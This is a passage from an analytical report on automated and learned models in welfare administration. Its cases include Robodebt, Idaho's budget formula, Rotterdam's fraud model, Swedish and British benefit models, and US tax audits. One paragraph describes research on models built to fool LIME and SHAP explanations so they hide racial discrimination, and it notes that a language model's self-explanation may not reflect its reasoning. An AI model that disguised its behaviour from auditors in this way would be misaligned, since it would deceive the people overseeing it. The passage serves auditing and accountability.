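An appeal may not stop an agency from collecting the money. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia normally refrain from recovering a debt while someone disputes it. Two years later, the Australian Council of Social Service said that the agency was still recovering disputed debts by default, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*.

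### Contesting a rule and contesting a score

An agency that relies on income averaging makes the specific claim that Ruth earned $400 in each of thirteen weeks. She can disprove it with her dismissal letter. She can also argue that the law counts wages in the weeks when she earned them. If she wins that argument, it applies to everyone whose wages the agency averaged.

A claimant cannot disprove a risk score by proving that she owes nothing. Suppose a model gives her claim a 0.38 probability of being incorrect. Even if her claim is correct, the score may still be accurate, because it implies that 62% of similar claims are correct.

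She can still object that the agency gave the model wrong facts about her, or that it should not use a certain fact at all. But to show that the model overstates the risk for people like her, she would need the outcomes of many other cases, not just payslips.

A claimant may also have no right to appeal a fraud score. Australian law generally allows review only of final decisions, which excludes a score that merely selects people for a check. Carney thinks this is right for individual appeals, because being selected by a score affects the claimant no more than being selected by an investigator. He still thinks regulators should check such scores for bias.

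He takes the opposite view of the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a logistic regression that assigns unemployed Australians to different levels of employment support. The level affects whether they can meet the conditions for their payments, but they cannot appeal against their level. The government has not disclosed how the formula works, and in May 2026 it announced that it would replace the instrument.

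Carney's distinction is sound only if selection itself has no consequences, which means the agency keeps paying while it checks and draws no conclusion from a failure to reply. Britain's tax authority suspended child benefit before asking parents whether they had emigrated, and Robodebt turned unanswered queries into debts. If a learned model chose who received letters like Robodebt's, it would in effect decide the cases of people who did not reply. Those people need a right of appeal as soon as the agency stops a payment or asserts a debt.

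### What a useful notice contains

New provisions in the law on Australia's disability insurance scheme are meant to ensure that notices disclose that a computer made the decision. Carney points out that the value of these provisions depends on what else the agency explains and whether people with different languages and levels of literacy can understand it. He thinks agencies should give notice as soon as the information is useful and repeat it when a right of appeal arises.

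For a debt based on a rule, the agency should state the assumption that could be wrong. It could write to Ruth:

> We think we overpaid you $2,400 over eight weeks. Your employer reported wages of $5,200 for the quarter, and we assumed you earned $400 every week. If you had no earnings while you received benefits, you owe us nothing. You can send us your dismissal letter or ask us to check with your employer. We will not collect any money while we look into this.

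The letter should also contain the dates, the legal provision, the full calculation, the appeal deadline and the name of someone she can call. If she does not reply, the agency should try another address and then contact the employer. The appeal deadline should run from the day she actually receives the decision.

A notice about a score needs different information:

> We have chosen your claim for a check. We have not found that you did anything wrong, and your payments will continue. A statistical model gave your claim a score of 0.38, and we check claims that score above 0.35. The score was higher because your job ended during the quarter and your declared wages differ from your employer's report. Please tell us if either fact is wrong.

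If the agency later concludes that Ruth owes money, it has to send her a second notice with the evidence for the debt. When a score determines the outcome, as with the level of employment support, the notice should explain what the result means for her and how to reach an official who can override it.

Ruth could not learn from either letter whether the model is accurate for people like her. The auditing body that the Royal Commission recommended could check this in a sample of cases, but Australia has not yet given any body a clear mandate to do so.

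## Secrecy and technical inscrutability

An agency that gives Ruth no reason for a decision may be withholding the reason, or it may not have one that a person could follow. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank people. A company or state can conceal how its system works. The people trying to understand it may lack the technical training. The third source is machine learning itself, because models at a useful scale do not produce results through steps that a person would recognise.

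A system is inscrutable if an expert could not explain why a person received a particular result even after the agency published everything, including code, data, manuals and legal advice. If an expert could explain it, the problem is secrecy or a lack of expertise, and publication with some expert help will solve it. The explanation must give a reason short enough to dispute, so rerunning the calculation and getting the same number is not sufficient.

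### The legal advice behind Robodebt

Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough that anyone who knew about the income averaging could explain why Owen supposedly owed $5,824 and what was wrong with that figure.

Officials hid legal advice about robodebt. Two departments were responsible for Australian welfare. Human Services paid the benefits and designed the scheme, while Social Services looked after the legislation. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that Social Services heard about the proposal in October 2014, sought its own legal advice, and learned in November that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", so the government would have had to change the law first. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a November email in which David Mason, an acting director at Social Services,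 refused to support the proposal for the same reason.

Social Services did not pass on the advice. According to SBS, Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had a chance to uncover the advice when he opened an investigation on 10 January 2017, after a wave of complaints. He used his statutory powers to request documents, including legal advice. Human Services withheld some of them, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or attempted to, in part by omitting the 2014 advice from the response to his first request. The commission found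 this to be corrupt conduct but did not refer her for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

Officials instead relied on the later advice that allowed averaging as a last resort. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* quotes the finding that this was "obviously inconsistent" with the 2014 advice. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, still questioned the scheme's legality in his draft report, but not in the final version. He told the Royal Commission that he should have referred Human Services to a tribunal. The Royal Commission found that his report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt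 lawfulness should have been obvious*. Averaging continued for another two and a half years.

A duty to publish algorithms would not have revealed the 2014 advice, since it was not part of the algorithm and governments usually keep legal advice confidential. But a government could be required to publish the legal provision behind each step of a calculation without disclosing its legal advice. Officials would have had no good provision to cite for the step that turned annual income into fortnightly income.

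### Idaho's secret budget formula

Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, gives adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho individual annual budgets for home care. In 2011 many of these budgets fell sharply, by as much as 40% according to the lawsuit that followed (the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*). Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the claimants, told Stanley (2017, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*) that when he asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, it replied that this was a trade secret. He sued in January 2012, and within weeks a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

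The calculation turned out to be simple. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how an assessor visited the claimant, ticked boxes on a form of about six pages, and typed the answers into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet started from a fixed amount and added or subtracted dollars for each answer. For one claimant, K.C., it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving a subtotal of $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

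Idaho had derived the formula from past cases with statistical software, which made it a learned model. The formula was still readable, so the problem was secrecy rather than technical inscrutability. Once the claimants' experts had the formula and the data behind it, they could identify the flaws.

The state began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had identification numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others had missing or absurd entries, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The software could use only 733 records, or 21% of the original set. The court says that 66% went unused, which is roughly right if the first 1,300 are excluded. One region had too few records for its size. Officials knew they should recalibrate the formula every year but had not, and they had never checked how many people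 received too little.

The state itself estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants an inadequate budget, or 360 to 540 of about 3,600 people. Before the state abolished its review of budgets, staff had raised 62% of those they reconsidered. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to complain, so this figure isn't an error rate for the whole programme. The court held in March 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, and ordered the state to improve it and test it regularly.

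After the formula was published, claimants still lacked full access to the booklet behind the assessors' scores. The booklet was copyrighted and about 20 pages long, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Claimants could look at particular answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. The publisher feared for its sales and worried that people would learn which answers to give. The court ruled that claimants must be able to use the relevant pages, and suggested a confidentiality order to protect the publisher. According to the ACLU of Idaho (2023), the state later adopted a different assessment and withheld that manual too, until another ruling went against it.

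Burrell's second source of opacity was also present. When Eppink questioned officials under oath about how the assessment became a dollar figure, each said somebody else knew. The officials didn't understand the formula, though nobody had hidden it from them. Testing it cost Eppink's side about $50,000, which few claimants could have paid. Almost 39% of participants also had no legal guardian or conservator to act for them.

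The plaintiffs won the case and the parties settled in 2016, but ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says that the state has still not introduced a fair system, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process.

### Evidence and success in court

The Idaho claimants obtained the evidence and then won. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) looked for this pattern in 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. He found the cases through legal databases, enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and advocacy groups. He coded a case as a success if the people affected won a judgment, an injunction, a regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. He coded access to evidence as full, partial or absent. The table combines full and partial access and leaves out cases still in progress.

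| Cases | With access to evidence | Without access |
|---|---:|---:|
| All areas | 101 of 109 succeeded (93%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Government benefits | 20 of 20 | 1 of 3 |

California was the only benefits case in which a challenge succeeded without access to the system's inner workings. Public outcry and pressure from legislators ended mass lockouts from unemployment accounts there.

Stewart notes that these numbers do not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the data. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Government agencies and well-funded organisations usually get the evidence, but they also have better lawyers.

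The coding adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are better able to do. He did all the coding himself, although he recoded 50 cases two weeks later and reached the same verdict on access in 47 of them. He coded access as "full" in the challenge to SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud system, although the government had never disclosed the risk model when a court struck the system down in 2020. He also coded access as "full" for Robodebt, but the government conceded the decisive case in 2019, more than three years before the Royal Commission published its evidence. The benefits group includes two cases about the British Post Office's accounting software.

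The study's smaller finding is more useful. In four cases, people received a detailed explanation but no evidence to check it against, and all four failed. Four cases prove little, but the reason is easy to see. If an agency tells Ruth that her score was high because her wages didn't match, she understands the decision but can't tell whether the software read the wage report correctly.

### What publishing 500 trees reveals

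Suppose an agency publishes a gradient-boosted model of 500 small decision trees. Each tree applies five yes-or-no tests in sequence, so it has up to 32 end points, and the whole model has up to 16,000. Ruth's claim goes through 2,500 tests. The software then adds up 500 small numbers, one from each tree, and converts the total to a probability, as in the French benefit score.

Publication helps a lot even here. An expert can see which facts the model uses, check whether the agency calculated Ruth's score correctly, and spot a wrong date in her file. The expert can also change one fact and run the model again, or run it on thousands of invented claimants to see which groups score highest, as journalists did with a welfare-fraud model from Rotterdam.

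The expert still can't give her a short reason, because each tree contributes very little and the effect of one fact depends on many others. The complete answer to "why 0.60?" is the list of 500 numbers. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* (2024) distinguishes opacity in inference (how a finished model gets from input to output) from opacity in training (how the model came to be that way). Publishing the trees doesn't show how training produced them either, unless the agency also releases the past cases, which contain other people's private records.

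### What explanation methods compute

Post-hoc explanation methods, of which LIME and SHAP are two common examples, are meant to supply the missing reason after the model has produced its score. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Ruth's claim, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the scores of the copies most like hers. SHAP divides the score among the facts in her claim using the Shapley value, a method from game theory.

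A small example with only two facts shows how SHAP works.

| Job ended during the quarter | Wages differ from employer's report | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.10 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 |

Both facts apply to Ruth, so her score is 0.60, which is 0.50 higher than the score of a claimant with neither. SHAP introduces the facts in every possible order and averages what each one adds. If the job comes first, it adds nothing and the wages then add 0.50. If the wages come first, they add 0.10 and the job then adds 0.40. On average, the job contributes 0.20 and the wages 0.30, for a total of 0.50.

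The arithmetic is right, but Ruth could easily misread it. She might subtract 0.20 from 0.60 and think that her score without the job loss would be 0.40, when the table shows that it would be 0.20.

The answer also depends on whom the agency compares Ruth with. Suppose it chooses a claimant who has a wage discrepancy but kept her job, because everyone on its list has a discrepancy. The wages then contribute nothing, since both claimants have the discrepancy, and the job loss contributes 0.40. This explanation and the earlier one both correctly describe the same model and the same claimant. An agency that does not want to admit how much it penalises people for losing their jobs can give the earlier one.

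Developers can also design models to fool these methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, some of which could never occur, and a model can be trained to recognise them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but not on the artificial ones. The explanations often attributed the decisions to a harmless fact instead of race. Asking a language model to explain its own answer is no safer, because the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer.

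Explanation methods are still useful to people who build and audit models, who can try several comparisons and look for strange results. But these methods are a poor basis for a letter to Ruth, who sees one explanation and can't check it.

### The case for simpler models

Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that agencies should use models that people can read rather than try to explain complex ones. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be just as complex.

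Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She argues that the difference is often negligible for data in meaningful columns, such as age or income. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her best-known example is a set of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

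Benefit records are mostly data of this kind, so her argument applies here. Poretschkin's semi-automated credit scorecard was barely better than the manual one, though both were fairly simple. *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023) compared regression with more complex models for predicting long-term unemployment from German administrative records. The models differed considerably in whom they flagged. If two models are about equally accurate and only one flags Ruth, her score depends partly on which model the agency happened to pick.

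Rudin's claim is weaker for letters and scanned documents, which aren't already organized into columns. Simple models can also take more skill to build, as Rudin accepts. Even a small gain in accuracy from a complex model can matter. If it raises precision from 30% to 33% over 10,000 checks, 300 fewer honest people are investigated.

People may not notice a model's mistakes even when the model is readable. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large errors, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. Idaho's formula was also readable, but the state's officials did not understand it.

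These replies justify exceptions, but the agency should have to make the case for one. Rudin suggests that organisations using a complex model should at least report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. This would take little work for a benefits agency, which already has the data, and it would show whether giving up readability avoids 300 needless checks or brings no benefit.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

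To address secrecy, agencies should have to disclose a system's legal basis, data sources, test results and any manual that determines a score. This duty should not be limited to AI, which would exclude Robodebt, or to code, which would leave out the legal advice and Idaho's booklet. Agencies also need to settle what they will disclose before they buy software. The 2023 ruling left Idaho to choose between releasing the manual and finding another assessment, a choice that would have been easier before it signed the contract.

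Algorithm registers only partly address secrecy. According to Peljto and colleagues, Britain made its disclosure standard compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but no country has enforceable and comprehensive rules. The Dutch standard has no separate field for training data. Peljto and colleagues cite Nieuwenhuizen's findings that only 5% of Dutch entries included a fundamental rights assessment and that watchdogs considered the published information of limited use. She also found that filling in an entry made officials consider a system's justification and legal basis. That could help in an agency that has overlooked the law, but Robodebt's officials had been told about the legal problem. An ombudsman facing deliberate concealment needs penalties for officials who withhold documents, and has to be willing to use his powers when he has doubts.

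When people lack the expertise to understand a formula, publishing it helps only if someone pays for an expert. A public body could test the formula once for everybody, at a cost similar to Eppink's $50,000, or about $14 per participant in Idaho.

People can test how an inscrutable model behaves, even though more disclosure won't make it understandable. Stewart proposes giving anyone who receives an adverse decision 30 days to request access to a copy of the model and submit up to 50 altered versions of their case. Ruth could discover that her score falls from 0.60 to 0.20 if she changes the answer about her job. For fraud detection, he would give this access only to licensed representatives, so that fraudsters can't use it to learn how to avoid detection. These tests would show what the model responds to, but not whether the response is justified. To check that, the agency has to compare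 scores with the facts in a random sample of cases and publish the error rates for different groups.

If a simpler model does nearly as well in these tests, the agency should use it. If only the complex model is accurate enough, the agency can use it only to choose which claims an official checks, and keep paying Ruth in the meantime. Any debt would then have to be based on her payslips and the law, and she could dispute both without knowing anything about the 500 trees.

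## Wrong targets, inherited bias and drift in learned models

Errors can enter a welfare fraud model at every step of its development and use. An agency first collects claims that its investigators have already checked. Developers then fit a model to separate the claims where investigators found something wrong from the rest, and the agency uses the model to choose which current claims to check.

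| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Each past investigation becomes a "yes" or a "no" | "Yes" may cover honest mistakes as well as fraud, and people whom nobody investigated have no label |
| Features | Developers turn each file into facts such as age or number of appointments | A fact can stand in for ethnicity or record a caseworker's prejudice |
| Fitting | Software finds the combinations of facts that best reproduce the labels | The model reproduces any bias in how the agency chose and judged its past cases |
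| Threshold | The agency sets a cut-off that gives its investigators enough work | Staffing determines how much suspicion is enough |
| Checks | Investigators examine the flagged claims | Honest people bear the cost, and the results may become labels for the next model, which can entrench an old pattern of suspicion |

Suppose an agency has 30,000 claimants and enough staff to check the 1,000 with the highest scores. The 1,000th score is 0.62, so that becomes the threshold. Ruth, whose café closed partway through the quarter, scores 0.55 and is not checked. A year later the agency has twice as many investigators, so the threshold falls to 0.51 and an investigator writes to her, although nothing about her claim has changed.

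### What stands in for fraud

Fraud requires intent, which no database records. Agencies therefore use a proxy target, a measurable substitute for what they want to know. MiDAS used a mismatch in wages as a proxy for overpayment and an unanswered questionnaire as a proxy for intent. In a learned model, the label is the proxy target.

Rotterdam's developers labelled past investigations "yes fraud" or "no fraud". According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, "yes" covered accidental breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. A model fitted to those labels predicts breaches of either kind. People with changing households or irregular pay have more to report and more chances to get it wrong, so they may well score high even if they never meant to cheat.

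The Swedish Social Insurance Agency has a similar problem with its benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. Staff checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. They did not investigate whether the parents had intended this, but the agency classed every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud. These made up nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a four-day cut-off would have reduced the share to just over 6%. The agency would not explain why it had chosen two.

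The agency's record in court gives little support to the higher estimate. In 2022 it investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, of which 249 ended in a conviction or a plea bargain. Prosecutors can fail to prove a fraud that did happen, so the court figures don't give the true number of frauds either.

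### Race and the target of US tax audits

The choice of target can also determine which racial group an authority investigates more. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) analysed about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, so the study estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and neighbourhood, and checked this method against records of self-reported race. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a range that reflects the uncertainty in the race estimates.

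Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. The IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Software chose most of these audits without any information on race. Differences in underreported tax did not explain the gap, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often at every level of underreporting.

The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. They used nearly 72,000 of the audits that the IRS conducts, almost line by line, on a random sample of taxpayers. These audits showed what a cross-section of people really owed. Ordinary audits were little use because they reveal outcomes only for the cases someone chose to investigate, a problem called selective labels. The simulations kept the overall audit rate for claimants at about 1.45%. The rows marked "known" use the true amounts,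 which the IRS could never have in advance, and the other rows use a learned model's predictions of them.

| Who gets audited | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Those who overclaimed the most in credits (known) | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Those who overclaimed the most in credits (predicted) | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Those who underreported the most tax (known) | 0.74% | 1.63% |
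| Those who underreported the most tax (predicted) | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The main IRS program for these audits looked for overclaimed credits. The disparity reverses when the target is all unpaid tax instead. Among claimants of this credit, the people who underreport the most tend to have business income and hide enough of it to appear poor, and they are disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants' returns seem to break the rules on claiming children more often, which increases overclaimed credits.

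That target has a practical defence, because the IRS can check by letter whether a child qualifies, while business accounts take more work. Elzayn and colleagues accept that pursuing all unpaid tax would cost more per audit, though it would also uncover more money. The IRS keeps its selection methods secret, so their conclusion about the cause is an inference, but it is a fairly strong one because their model of overclaimed credits produces audit rates close to the actual ones.

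The learned model accounts for only part of this disparity. An official with perfect information who ranked returns by overclaimed credits would still audit Black claimants 1.9 times as often as others. Relying on predictions instead raises the ratio to 2.6. The researchers suggest that the available data, such as proxies for who has custody of a child, may predict less well for one group than another.

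### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam used a learned model from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. The city ranked recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 a year from the top of the list. Some only had to supply bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

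Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their investigation of the model in 2023, after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. The city gave the reporters the code and the finished model but refused to release the training data. It sent charts instead, and the reporters found the underlying records, without names, in the charts' source code. The city said this should not have happened.

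The model used gradient boosting with 500 decision trees, each containing up to nine questions. Its inputs were 315 pieces of information about a person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of a relationship and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. About 20 concerned language, including a code for the language the person spoke. Many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and people with this code were over-represented among the high scores.

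The training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023). Some people were chosen at random, but others were investigated because of anonymous tips or campaigns against a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half had a "yes" label, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other factor, with nearly three times the weight of the next.

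The reporters tested each fact in two ways. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women in the training data. Then they made copies of the data that differed only in that fact, for example with everyone set to male in one copy and female in the other, and ran both through the model. The second test isolates the effect of the fact itself. In both tests, they counted people as flagged if their scores passed the cut-off for the top tenth of the training data.

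The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men and gave younger people higher scores. People with financial difficulties were more than twice as likely as others to score over the cut-off. Recording everyone's Dutch as poor instead of good made a flag 2.22 times as likely. Parents were over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7, but recording everyone as a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other facts that go with having children.

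Changing several traits at once had larger effects. When the reporters gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother with money problems, more than 26% passed the cut-off, over five times the share when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man. Some of these profiles were implausible, because the method could make a pensioner the parent of a toddler. The reporters repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results.

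The reporters never received the labels, so they couldn't tell whether the groups with high scores had also broken the rules more often. The available evidence still suggests that the model was not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. If random checks find irregularities in 21% of cases, checks of cases selected by the model would find them in about 32%, and roughly two in three investigations would find nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh if the city's figure is right.

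Rotterdam accepted the main findings, said that its own tests had revealed similar bias, and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It had changed the set of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The code contained a script to check whether groups such as women or young people were over-represented, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

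### Sweden's parental benefit

Rotterdam's missing labels matter because groups may differ in how often they make mistakes. Reporters did obtain outcomes for the Swedish sick-child benefit. The Social Insurance Agency refused to release them, but an independent supervisory body provided data on 6,129 applicants whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had selected 1,047 of them at random and 5,082 with a learned model.

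The model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men, and people with a foreign background nearly 2.5 times as often as people with a Swedish one. The ratio was about 3 for people who earned below the median income and 3.3 for those without a university degree. The ratios were similar among applicants who had made no mistakes.

Such ratios do not by themselves prove that a model treats a group unfairly. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 100 mistakes in the first group and 200 in the second. A model flags 50 people in the first group and 100 in the second, and it is right half the time in both. It therefore wrongly flags 25 of 900 blameless people in the first group (2.8%) and 50 of 800 in the second (6.3%). Precision is equal and the model catches a quarter of the mistakes in each group, but a blameless person in the second group is more than twice as likely to face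 an investigation. When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't equalize precision, the share of mistakes caught and the share of blameless people flagged all at once.

No such defence applies to the treatment of women in Sweden, who made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. The model was also slightly less precise for women. The evidence on the other groups is more mixed. The model was 1.20 times as precise for people with a foreign background as for those with a Swedish one, so flags on them were more often justified. But they still accounted for a larger share of the flags than of the mistakes in the random sample. The model missed more of the mistakes made by men, graduates, higher earners and people with a Swedish background.

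The agency did not dispute the analysis, but replied that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a person makes the final decision. It had also designed its own fairness test, which the 2017 data would have passed. The first step allows a group's share of the flagged cases to differ from its share of a random sample by up to 30 percentage points, as long as the share does not double or halve. If half of applicants are women, women could make up almost 80% of the people investigated and the system would still pass that step.

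IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, opened an inquiry in June 2025. On 5 September, the welfare agency told IMY that it had withdrawn the model just over a month earlier. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that IMY then closed the case, so it never ruled on the model. The agency said it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and in November 2025 it had no plans to resume. Employers now send the agency data on absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate. These data can show whether a parent missed work on a given day, so the agency has less need to guess from the parent's characteristics.

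### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can request an advance to cover the time before their first payment. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a learned model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. An official then approves or refuses each flagged request.

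An internal DWP analysis from February 2024 found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP released it to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information rules. After criticism from a parliamentary committee, DWP agreed to publish such analyses, and the first was *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It covers the year to March 2025. It measures how often the model refers a group's requests to an official and how often the official then refuses them. The table gives both rates relative to a comparison group.

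| Group | Compared with | Referral | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

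The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are the most worrying. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct only slightly more than half as often. The ratio of 49 for the oldest group looks worse, but it is based on 0.1% of the data because few people over 65 can claim Universal Credit.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It argued that an official always makes the decision, that the model finds fraud about three times as often as random checks, and that legitimate requests it flags typically take only one extra day. The officials don't know which requests the model flagged, which is a good safeguard against automation bias. DWP also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

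DWP's fairness test is too lenient in one respect. It compares how often the model refers different groups and how often those referrals are right, and it counts a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. Couples pass because the model refers them slightly less often than single people. But referrals of couples were right only about a quarter as often, so a referred couple is much more likely than a referred single person to have done nothing wrong. DWP saw a problem when it found the same drop in accuracy among older people.

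The analysis also couldn't cover most protected groups, because DWP wanted at least 70% of claimants to have answered its equality questions and too few of those with high scores had done so. DWP tested only one characteristic protected by British equality law, which was age. It said that nationality was not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality.

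In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concludes that safeguards were effective, partly because confidential evidence from DWP had shown that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor". That can be true even though the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. A model without a nationality field can still treat nationalities differently if it uses other facts that correlate with nationality, such as a recent first job in Britain. Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment of a protected group through such correlated features. Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't rule it out, but DWP's figures don't prove that it occurred here, because officials refused flagged requests from both groups at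 about the same rate.

The direct savings have been small. DWP told MPs that over three years officials had rejected about 7,000 requests the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. It credited its wider controls with preventing much more fraud indirectly. The department sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in a further letter in July 2026, which Parliament published in September.

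### What hand-written profiles share and what learning adds

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background without using a learned model. It pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and it used a hand-written risk profile to choose which of them to check. The profile gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those whose address was close to their parents'. It did not include ethnicity, but students with a migration background fitted it more often. The Dutch government apologised in 2024.

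Officials can have innocent reasons for every line of a profile like this. A student who claims to live one street away from her parents does look more suspicious than one who has moved across the country. But students from some communities are more likely to stay close to home, and checking the profile's results by ethnicity would have revealed that it flagged them more often. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone could have identified the biases in Rotterdam's system before its launch by examining the categories in the data and their history in Dutch welfare.

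That is probably true of the language variables, but less likely for the effects that came only from fitting the model. In Rotterdam, caseworkers were less likely to have entered a comment on the "attitude" of people with poor Dutch. Leaving this comment blank in the reporters' migrant profile raised its score slightly. An official would be unlikely to write a rule that treats an empty comment box as a sign of fraud. The model learned the correlation because it helped to reproduce the labels.

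Learned models can also discriminate through combinations of facts that seem harmless one at a time. Suppose that among both immigrant claimants and other claimants, half moved in the past year and half share an address. An auditor who compares the groups on either fact alone finds no difference. But both facts are true of 40 of every 100 immigrants, compared with 10 of every 100 others. A model that flags people with both facts will select immigrants four times as often.

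An official could also write that combined rule as a single condition, which a colleague or a court could question. Rotterdam's model could have spread the same pattern over hundreds of decision trees. Poor Dutch language skills more than doubled the chance of an investigation, but this wasn't visible in any line of the model's code, so the reporters had to run the model on altered copies of thousands of people's records to discover it.

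Proxies are also harder to remove from a learned model. DUO could have deleted the distance to the parents' home from its profile, but if Rotterdam had deleted the language test result from its model, other variables about contacts and meetings with the city would still have recorded who had passed the test. Amsterdam later tried a much smaller model with 15 features, none of which explicitly referred to gender or racial background.

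### When a model goes out of date

A model can also lose accuracy after its launch because the world, the law or the population has changed since developers built it. This is called drift. Agencies can measure it by tracking calibration, the match between scores and outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of claims scored 0.3 turn out to be wrong.

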